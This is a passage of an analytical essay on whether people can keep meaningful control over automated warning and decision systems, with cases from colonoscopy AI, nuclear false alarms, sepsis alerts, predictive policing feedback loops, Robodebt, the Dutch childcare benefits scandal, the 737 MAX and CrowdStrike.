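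The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference could be due to chance. An earlier trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, so the same doctors with similar patients should have reached about 34 per cent. Either the doctors' decline also affected their examinations with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. A difference in patients could explain much of the fall without any loss of skill, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

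Zhou reports that across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of this gap arose because exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at working without it. Zhou replies that supporting this would require checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

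A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from their rate before AI once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

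Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. People may pay less attention while they expect help to return, and become attentive again once they know it is gone. If so, the danger is greatest when a system that people use every day fails without warning. But the Norwegian study counted only larger polyps, and some of its less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last period. It could therefore have missed a modest loss of skill.

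### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Military officers have faced the same problem with far more at stake. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the bomber command in Nebraska and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test of the warning software had reached the live system, the kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow's theory of normal accidents predicts. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him on board.

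In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 220. The numbers kept changing, and the screens at the Pentagon did not match. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again checked with the warning stations, which had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had been putting twos in place of zeros in routine messages. The officers had little time in either case, since a missile from the Soviet Union could arrive in about half an hour and one from a nearby submarine in perhaps ten minutes.

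On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the computers reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The system classed the warning as highly reliable. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance, so Petrov could not check the warning against another source. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been no more than 50 percent sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

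In the two American cases, people did well largely because they could check other sensors. Suppose a second detector, independent of the first and equally accurate, checks the 10,098 alarms raised at the low threshold. It would confirm about 98 of the true alarms and only about 100 of the false ones, raising precision from 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

Petrov had to rely on his idea of what an attack would look like. The same reasoning would have misled the officers in 1979, because the test data were meant to resemble a real attack.

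These cases show that people can correct a false warning within minutes, but not that they can reliably tell false warnings from true ones, because there was never an attack to detect. An officer who called every warning false would have been right every time during the Cold War but useless in a real attack. The evidence is also biased, since a mistake that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Petrov's decision alone did not prevent a war. If he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation, though we don't know whether they would have.

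### Warnings of sepsis

Hospitals offer better evidence, because they see thousands of real emergencies as well as false alarms. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in deaths. In 2018 Epic, whose medical-records software many American hospitals use, introduced a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis.

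*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model caught 843 of these, or 33 per cent. It gave alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, and 12 per cent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributed the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis.

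The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of alerts were true, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version. In the cases the new version caught, the typical warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

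A better model can still produce mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition. In the Michigan studies, both versions wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of patients without sepsis, but the second caught 60 per cent of cases, up from 33 per cent. Still, only 13 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis occurred in about 4 per cent of visits in the later study, compared with 7 per cent of stays in the earlier one. At the earlier rate, about 21 per cent of flagged patients would have had sepsis.

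Hospitals choose their own thresholds for this model, and the right one is hard to guess. On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it intended, or alert its nurses far more often.

The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest score, they found about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is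 closer to what a nurse would experience.

Many hospitals reduce the burden by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours, whether or not those alerts are correct. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became little better than chance at separating patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not. They think early false alarms silenced later warnings about the same patients. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend muting in their 2026 study, and a hospital with exhausted nurses may have little choice.

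A warning system with low precision can still be useful. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without alerts from the first version of Epic's warning system, which had done badly at Michigan. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. In results published in 2022, patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The alerts seem to have helped partly because someone was responsible for acting on them.

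Larger trials have since found fewer deaths with sepsis alerts. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic alerts in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. They reported in JAMA in 2025 that the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15 per cent lower with the alerts, after adjustment. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so hospitals may not need sophisticated AI to get much of the benefit.

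Also in 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported a year-long trial, in 74 American hospital units, of a system that warns when a patient is seriously declining. It estimates risk largely from how often nurses check a patient and what they choose to record, since worried nurses check more often. Patients in units with the system had about a 36 per cent lower risk of death at any given time, and they went home sooner. More of them were moved unexpectedly to intensive care, perhaps because staff noticed their decline earlier. Because the system relies on nurses' judgement, it will work only as long as they keep watching their patients closely.

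### How to tell whether people are still in control

A written right to overrule a warning system is poor evidence that people can use that right well, but a hospital or a river authority can measure whether they do. The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of warnings that people reject. A rate close to zero may mean that the system is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its warnings. A rate close to 100 per cent may mean that staff are ignoring the system or that they are correctly dismissing false alarms.

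*Override accuracy*, the share of rejections that turn out to be right, helps to show whether people are judging warnings or dismissing them automatically. For example, two hospitals might each receive 1,000 alerts, 150 of them true, and dismiss 800. At the first, nurses dismiss only 10 true alerts, so they are right 98.75 per cent of the time. At the second, nurses dismiss alerts without reading them and reject 120 true ones, but they are still right 85 per cent of the time because 85 per cent of all alerts are false. High override accuracy is therefore evidence of judgement only to the extent that it exceeds the share of all alerts that are false.

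These measures miss the dangers that a system never flags. Airport security services test for this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. A hospital could give doctors old scans that the AI had misread. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. It is therefore safer to run such tests outside daily work.

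The *time to decide* also matters, both how much people have and how much they use. The engineer at our dam has too little, however skilled she is. If checking a patient's record takes two minutes and nurses dismiss most alerts within three seconds, they have probably stopped checking. Fast decisions are less worrying when a nurse at the bedside can already see how the patient is doing.

Finally, people can practise with the system off, and their employer can compare the results with earlier ones. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in the share of colonoscopies that find adenomas, researchers need about 820 colonoscopies from each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before they started using AI, so at that rate one doctor would need nearly five years to do that many. A doctor could therefore lose a fifth of her ability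 to find adenomas without being able to tell from her own results. A hospital can pool the results of many doctors, but it can measure their unaided skill only if it keeps some examinations free of AI.

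## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A hospital can usually find out which patients developed sepsis, including those it didn't flag. Some monitoring systems don't allow this kind of check because they collect data mainly where they have already predicted trouble. A wrong prediction can then produce records that seem to confirm it.

*Predictive policing* uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Suppose a city has one patrol and two districts, North and South, with equal crime. By chance, the police have recorded 11 offences in North and 10 in South. Each day, software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded offences, where the patrol records 5 more. After ten days, the totals are 61 in North and 10 in South. If the patrol had alternated between the districts, the totals would be 36 and 35.

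A police chief who checks the forecasts will be impressed, because the software chose North every day and the patrol found crime there every day. She can overrule the software at any time, but the record gives her no reason to. Control requires observing the effects of an intervention, but here the last decision determines where the police look for crime.

The example assumes that police learn about crime only by patrolling. Many burglary victims call the police regardless of where officers are patrolling, while drug possession is mostly recorded when an officer finds it. The risk of a feedback loop therefore depends heavily on the type of crime.

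### Drawing patrols from an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a less rigid rule. They modelled it with an urn containing red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The balls represent recorded crimes, so a district with 60 per cent of the record has a 60 per cent chance of the next visit.

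The assumptions are generous to the police. An officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate, and the aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. At first, all the data come from patrols.

Even if the two districts have equal crime, the patrols may not end up evenly split, because early luck has lasting effects, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. The final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 11 and 10, the first district's final share lies between about 42 and 63 per cent in roughly two cases out of three.

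If crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent. But this can take a very long time. At those rates, if each district starts with ten balls and luck is average, the district with more crime still gets only about two thirds of the patrols after 30,000 recorded crimes.

Discarding old crime records, as real forecasting software does, speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate two Oakland neighbourhoods, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. The neighbourhood with 57 per cent of the crime ended up with practically all the patrols within 1,000 days.

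Reports from the public weaken the loop considerably. The table shows the busier district's long-run share of patrols in each of three pairs of districts, calculated with the model's formula.

| Crime rates | Correct share | Patrol records only | Patrol records and public reports weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% per visit | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 20% and 10% per visit | 67% | 100% | 73% |
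| 3.69 and 2.82 a day (Oakland) | 57% | 100% | 60% |

As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports cannot remove the error entirely, but the errors in the table, about two to six percentage points, are a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one district. These figures assume that reports reflect the true crime rate in every district. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call them, their reports will be misleading too.

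The proposed correction is to discard records in proportion to the patrols that produced them. Suppose 90 visits to one district produce 90 records and 10 visits to another produce 10. The police delete 90 per cent of the first district's records and 10 per cent of the second's, which leaves 9 from each. They delete only records of crimes that patrols discovered, and they do not need to change the forecasting software.

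In simulations of the PredPol algorithm, then one of the best-known American forecasting tools, the corrected forecasts fluctuated noisily around the right share. The method needs some patrols in every district, because no adjustment can account for crimes in a place nobody visited. Ensign and colleagues also warn that it may fail if officers or residents record crime at different rates in different places.

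### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that did not depend on the police. They chose drug use because people report it in a national health survey, and they combined the survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's.

The survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran the PredPol algorithm on the police records for 2011 and found that it would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They concluded that such software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

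One simulation of predictive policing tested for feedback by assuming that police would observe 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding the extra crimes to the record. The algorithm's confidence that crime was concentrated in those places then kept increasing. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop could occur but doesn't measure how strong one would be in a real city.

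Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because an independent survey of it existed, and that the argument applied to any record that reflected police attention. She added that the feedback result did not depend on the survey being accurate, since extra discoveries would distort even a representative record. That is right, but the distortion would be much smaller for crimes that patrols seldom discover.

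### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the crime record but not crime itself. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their payments enough to add half a point to the default rate. The bank predicts 10 per cent, but 15 per cent default. It retrains its model on the new data and predicts 15 per cent, but 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 20 per cent, where it matches the actual default rate. The model then looks accurate, even though half the defaults are due to the higher interest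 rates the bank charged because of its predictions.

When people act on a model's predictions, they produce new data. Perdomo and colleagues call the model *performatively stable* if no other model would fit that data better. Retraining on the data then returns the same model.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a single stable point. The measure of error must be smooth and curved enough to have one clear minimum, and the data must not react too strongly to changes in the model. Formally, ε must be less than γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data react, γ is the minimum curvature of the error and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. In the bank example, an extra point of predicted risk must add less than one point to the default rate. If it added 1.2 points, the bank would see default rates of 22 per cent, then 36, then 54, and its predictions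 would remain too low.

Retrained forecasts can also go back and forth forever. Suppose the police send many officers to a district whenever its forecast is high, and this prevents all crime there. The next forecast, trained on that day's data, is low, so the police leave and crime returns. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with this pattern.

A stable model does not always have the smallest possible prediction error. In another of their examples, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. With one set of numbers, the stable model correctly predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads. A model that predicts 83 per cent raises the true chance to 77 per cent. Its forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. When forecasts have only a weak influence, the stable model and the one with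 the least error must be close together.

However, both standards measure only the forecaster's errors, not whether borrowers are better off. A bank could reduce its prediction error by making people certain to default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines this gap between accuracy and value. It shows that forecasters can find predictions that influence events and still pass every computationally feasible test against the results.

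Patrols may discover more crime where predictive policing software sends them, which raises recorded crime, or deter crime there, which lowers it. Only evidence from real patrols can show which effect is larger.

### What the field trials could detect

The best-known trial took place in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports that on each of 510 days, officers received a map chosen at random from either the PredPol algorithm or a police analyst. Each map marked 20 squares, 150 metres on a side, for each shift. Officers did not know there were two kinds of map.

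On days when officers used the algorithm's map, its squares contained 4.2 per cent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, compared with 2.2 per cent for the analysts' squares. This is good evidence that the algorithm predicted recorded crime better than the analysts did, and victims had reported most of these crimes themselves.

The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that crime fell 7.4 per cent at average patrol levels, based on the relationship between patrol time and crime. But nobody assigned patrol time at random. On a busy day officers answer more calls and have less time for the marked squares, so crime can be higher when patrol time is lower even if patrols prevent nothing. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board.

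In one division, the algorithm's accuracy was 3.9 per cent on days when officers used its map and 4.7 per cent on days when they did not. Deterrence would lower accuracy in this way, but with about 40 correct predictions in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial could not have detected a feedback loop that built up over months. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and used the same growing record, so any distortion from one day's patrols could later affect the maps from both.

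A trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, was less encouraging. R Street's *What Works in American Policing* reports that the trial found no meaningful drop in property crime. It covered only a few districts, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also measured crime reduction, so its result is not evidence for or against a loop.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) re-examines the Los Angeles data for racial bias. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division were similar or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the marked squares, arrests roughly doubled, but so did recorded crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

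This test could detect a large change in who was arrested when the algorithm replaced the analysts, but not a bias that both maps shared. Brantingham and colleagues say that it does not show whether the arrests were fair in the first place. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They also thought the result might not hold for software trained on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. Drug possession, the subject of the Oakland simulation, is one such crime.

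Brantingham and colleagues also concede that the earlier estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because Lum and Isaac showed what could happen with crimes that police mostly discover, while the Los Angeles trials were fairly short and tested crimes that victims mostly report.

The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, noted that few independent studies existed because the companies had not released their raw data. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that a Markup investigation found far more predictions in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. A feedback loop could cause this pattern, but so could bias in the original records or real differences in the number of burglaries.

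### What the rules cover

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or a personality assessment. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places.

The Act will also require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs. But the police uses on the Act's high-risk list mainly involve assessing people and evidence, so this duty may not cover an ordinary map of predicted burglaries, even though such maps are the standard example of a feedback loop.

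The British government, which the Act does not bind, plans to do more forecasting. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*, the government has put £4 million into an interactive map of England and Wales that would predict theft, antisocial behaviour, knife crime and other violence. It expected prototypes by April 2026 and a full map by 2030. Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, has suggested using prediction to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls.

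Marsh's idea could produce the same loop as patrols, because officers would watch the listed men closely and record more of their offences. A list based on proven violence would be less prone to this than one based on police contacts, but it would still miss violent men whom nobody had reported.

Prediction is only a small part of current British plans. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a new national centre with £75 million over three years. Its first priorities include sorting digital evidence, detecting deepfakes and tracing stolen goods. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that the government has also promised a registry of police AI tools, which will describe how forces checked each tool's reliability. It would be useful for the registry to show how much of each tool's data comes from patrols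 the tool directs.

### Technology or institution?

The loop occurs only when police use a forecast to decide where to look, record the crime they find there, and someone treats those records as a fair sample of all crime. This can happen without a computer. A police chief with pins in a paper map could send every patrol to North, and Oakland's arrest record was already lopsided before Lum and Isaac ran any software on it. Ensign and colleagues' correction also changes the data the software receives and leaves the algorithm as it is.

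Dobbe also uses predictive policing as an example. Even if designers remove bias from the model, officers can make more arrests in heavily policed areas, and those arrests can become the next model's training data. He therefore wants designers to analyze the source of the data and the conduct of the police as well as the model.

The choice of software still makes a difference. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems using data from Baltimore. Racial bias grew in most scenarios but sometimes fell when the pattern of reported crime shifted, and the systems reacted differently to feedback. In one Los Angeles division, 62 per cent of the map squares chosen by the algorithm were still on its map thirty days later, compared with 3 per cent of those chosen by analysts. If a feedback loop does exist, software that keeps patrols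 in the same place gives it more time to take effect.

So the loop seems to come mainly from how institutions collect and use data, though the choice of software can strengthen or weaken it. Testing this judgement requires a measure of crime that does not depend on where police patrol. PredPol's founders adapted their algorithm from models of earthquake aftershocks, but seismologists have a large advantage over police because, in the words of a remark quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), "you have seismographs everywhere".

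Police have partial substitutes. Surveys can ask people about crimes they never reported, and insurers know about many stolen cars. Police records missed many assaults in Cardiff, so hospitals there have shared anonymous information about where people were injured. A force can also send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare how much crime they find per visit.

Patrols assigned by lottery would quickly expose a large distortion in the record. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 20 per cent of visits to another, about 200 visits to each are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Telling 10 per cent from 11 would take nearly 15,000 visits to each. A city could therefore find out within a few hundred visits that a record of 61 to 10 was badly wrong, but it might never learn whether North should get slightly more patrols than South.

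Researchers could separate the effect of the software from that of the institution by randomly assigning whole districts to use either software or analysts for a year or more. Each district would need its own record, unlike in Los Angeles, so that neither method affected the other's data. The researchers would track the gap between police records and the independent measure. The software would be contributing if the gap grew faster in its districts than in the analysts', but not if it grew equally in both. Some districts of each kind could also adjust their records for patrol time, to test whether better handling of the data was enough to stop the loop.

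## Can a failing system be corrected or withdrawn?

A city that discovers its crime forecasts are badly distorted has to repair the software or give it up. If control over a technology's use shrinks with time, as Collingridge and Hughes thought, doing either should be harder after ten years than after one. Four well-known failures and two withdrawals offer a rough test. In most of these cases somebody noticed the fault early, but the people who could have fixed it did not act on the warning.

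### False debts in Australia

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, so that people get help in the weeks when they earn little. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year. It then demanded repayment for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit it had paid.

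Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand, according to the overview of the official inquiry's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The new scheme, later known as Robodebt, was meant to process 866,857 with as little human involvement as possible.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she is entitled to the full $500 each fortnight, or $6,500 in total. Averaging spreads her $26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, or $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only $50, so she seems to have been overpaid $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. A 10 per cent penalty raises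 the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked full time for six months and then studied. An expert report to the inquiry, summarised on Austaxpolicy, found that among people with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. The use of averaging resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, because the law required earnings to be assessed by the fortnight, but the department had annual figures and so assessed them by the year.

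The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that year that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet.

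### Six cases compared

The other cases involve a Dutch crackdown on benefit fraud, an airliner, a security program, and two systems that authorities gave up in 2020.

| Case | What the system did | First credible warning | Who could stop it | What delayed them | What stopped it | Harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Demanded repayment of benefits on the basis of averaged income | 2014, from government lawyers and the department's own analysis | Ministers, department heads, courts | Expected savings, concealed legal advice | Court cases, November 2019 | $746 million refunded to about 381,000 people, at least two suicides |
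| Dutch childcare benefits | Selected parents for checks, after which officials reclaimed whole allowances over small errors | 2017, from the National Ombudsman and a tax authority lawyer | Ministers, parliament, the highest administrative court | Strict law, earlier rulings, pressure to fight fraud | A new ruling in October 2019, journalists and members of parliament | At least 10,000 people treated as fraudsters, hundreds of children removed from home |
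| Boeing 737 MAX | Pushed the aircraft's nose down on the reading of one sensor | 2012, from a test pilot's slow response | Boeing, aviation regulators | Competition, training costs, concealment | Worldwide grounding, March 2019 | 346 deaths |
| CrowdStrike update | Crashed the computers it was meant to protect | None for this update, but a rival had a similar failure in 2010 | CrowdStrike | No staged release | Withdrawal after 78 minutes | About 8.5 million computers disabled |
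| SyRI | Combined government records to flag possible fraud | 2014, from the Dutch privacy regulator | Ministers, parliament, courts | A law that authorised it, secrecy about its workings | Court ruling, February 2020 | Intrusion into residents' privacy |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | Forecast where property crime would occur | 2016, from research on feedback | Police chief, police commission | Police confidence, little independent evidence | Budget cuts after years of protest, April 2020 | Not measured |

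The delay between the warning and the halt ranges from more than two years in the Dutch benefits case to more than six for the 737 MAX. CrowdStrike acted within hours, but by then its update had done nearly all its damage.

### Technical obstacles

The technology itself was the main obstacle only in the CrowdStrike case. The company's software runs inside the core of Windows to detect attacks, and it receives frequent small updates on what to detect. On 19 July 2024, one update caused the program to try to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty, and the error crashed the whole computer.

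CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing at every start before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete a file, often one machine at a time. Most were working again within about ten days, but by then Delta Air Lines had cancelled some 7,000 flights.

This fits Wiener's argument that human criticism of a fast machine can come too late. But the speed was partly a design choice, as it was on the stock exchange. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers and waited an hour, the update would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases such updates in stages and lets customers delay them.

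The 737 MAX needed a fairly simple repair. Its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. In both crashes, that sensor failed and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that, before the MAX could fly again, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required the software to use data from both sensors.

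Boeing had reason to worry much earlier. Fortune (2020) describes a 2012 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, which he thought could be catastrophic. Boeing still assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not corrected. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. The authorities were able to stop the whole fleet within days, but did so only after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

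### Legal obstacles

The law can protect a failing system as well as stop one. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), the Dutch tax authority began in 2012 to treat parents as fraudsters if they made mistakes on forms or paid too little of their own contribution. It also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion.

Suppose a parent received an allowance of €10,000 and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare costs herself, but could prove only €900 of that payment. The tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back because of the missing €100. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

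Software helped choose which applications officials checked, but switching it off would not have changed what they demanded from the parents they investigated. DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all contributed to the wrong done to the parents. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) describes a later inquiry that blamed tougher fraud laws and cuts that left people with less help to complete their forms.

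In Australia the law favoured the recipients, but most of them did not benefit from it for years. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it treated the ruling as applying to one person and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling.

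The government also prevented outside checks from working. As the Attorney-General's Department recounts, officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and ministers then quoted his report to defend the scheme. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said the practice was unlawful, and nobody had the advice completed. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt to avoid a ruling. The government's most senior legal adviser gave his opinion that September, and on 19 November the minister announced that averaging would no longer be the sole basis for debts.

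These cases mostly favour the view that society and culture decide. People wrote the laws, interpreted them and hid legal advice. But the cases also give some support to Hughes, because a legal interpretation gathers momentum. When officials have made thousands of decisions based on one reading of a law, a court that rejects that reading may oblige the state to reopen them all.

### Money and reputation

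Robodebt shows how admitting a mistake can become more expensive every year. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each. At that rate, refunding everyone charged by January 2017 would have cost about $195 million, even if they had all already paid. The government also cancelled debts, for a total of $1.751 billion.

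A minister who expects to change jobs in two years may still prefer to wait, because a successor will probably have to pay the larger bill. The government had also budgeted for savings of $1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt. Momentum predicts financial obstacles like these. But stopping the scheme required little technical work. The minister gave the instruction on 8 November 2019 and announced the change eleven days later.

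Political attitudes made that instruction less likely. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had promised in 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The inquiry heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny, though ministers had given the opposite impression. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when newspapers were reporting many wrong debts.

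At Boeing, commercial competition was more important. The congressional investigation found that Boeing cut costs and kept to its production schedule because it was competing with the Airbus A320neo (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Dafoe's theory explains this pressure well, but is less able to explain why Boeing relied on a single sensor, since also using the one already installed on the other side would have cost little compared with losing the market.

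None of these cases gives much support to the idea that technology follows its own course. Efficiency does not explain why Robodebt kept running. Its online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many extra staff, and the inquiry could not say how many of the debts were worth the cost of collecting.

### What replaced the systems

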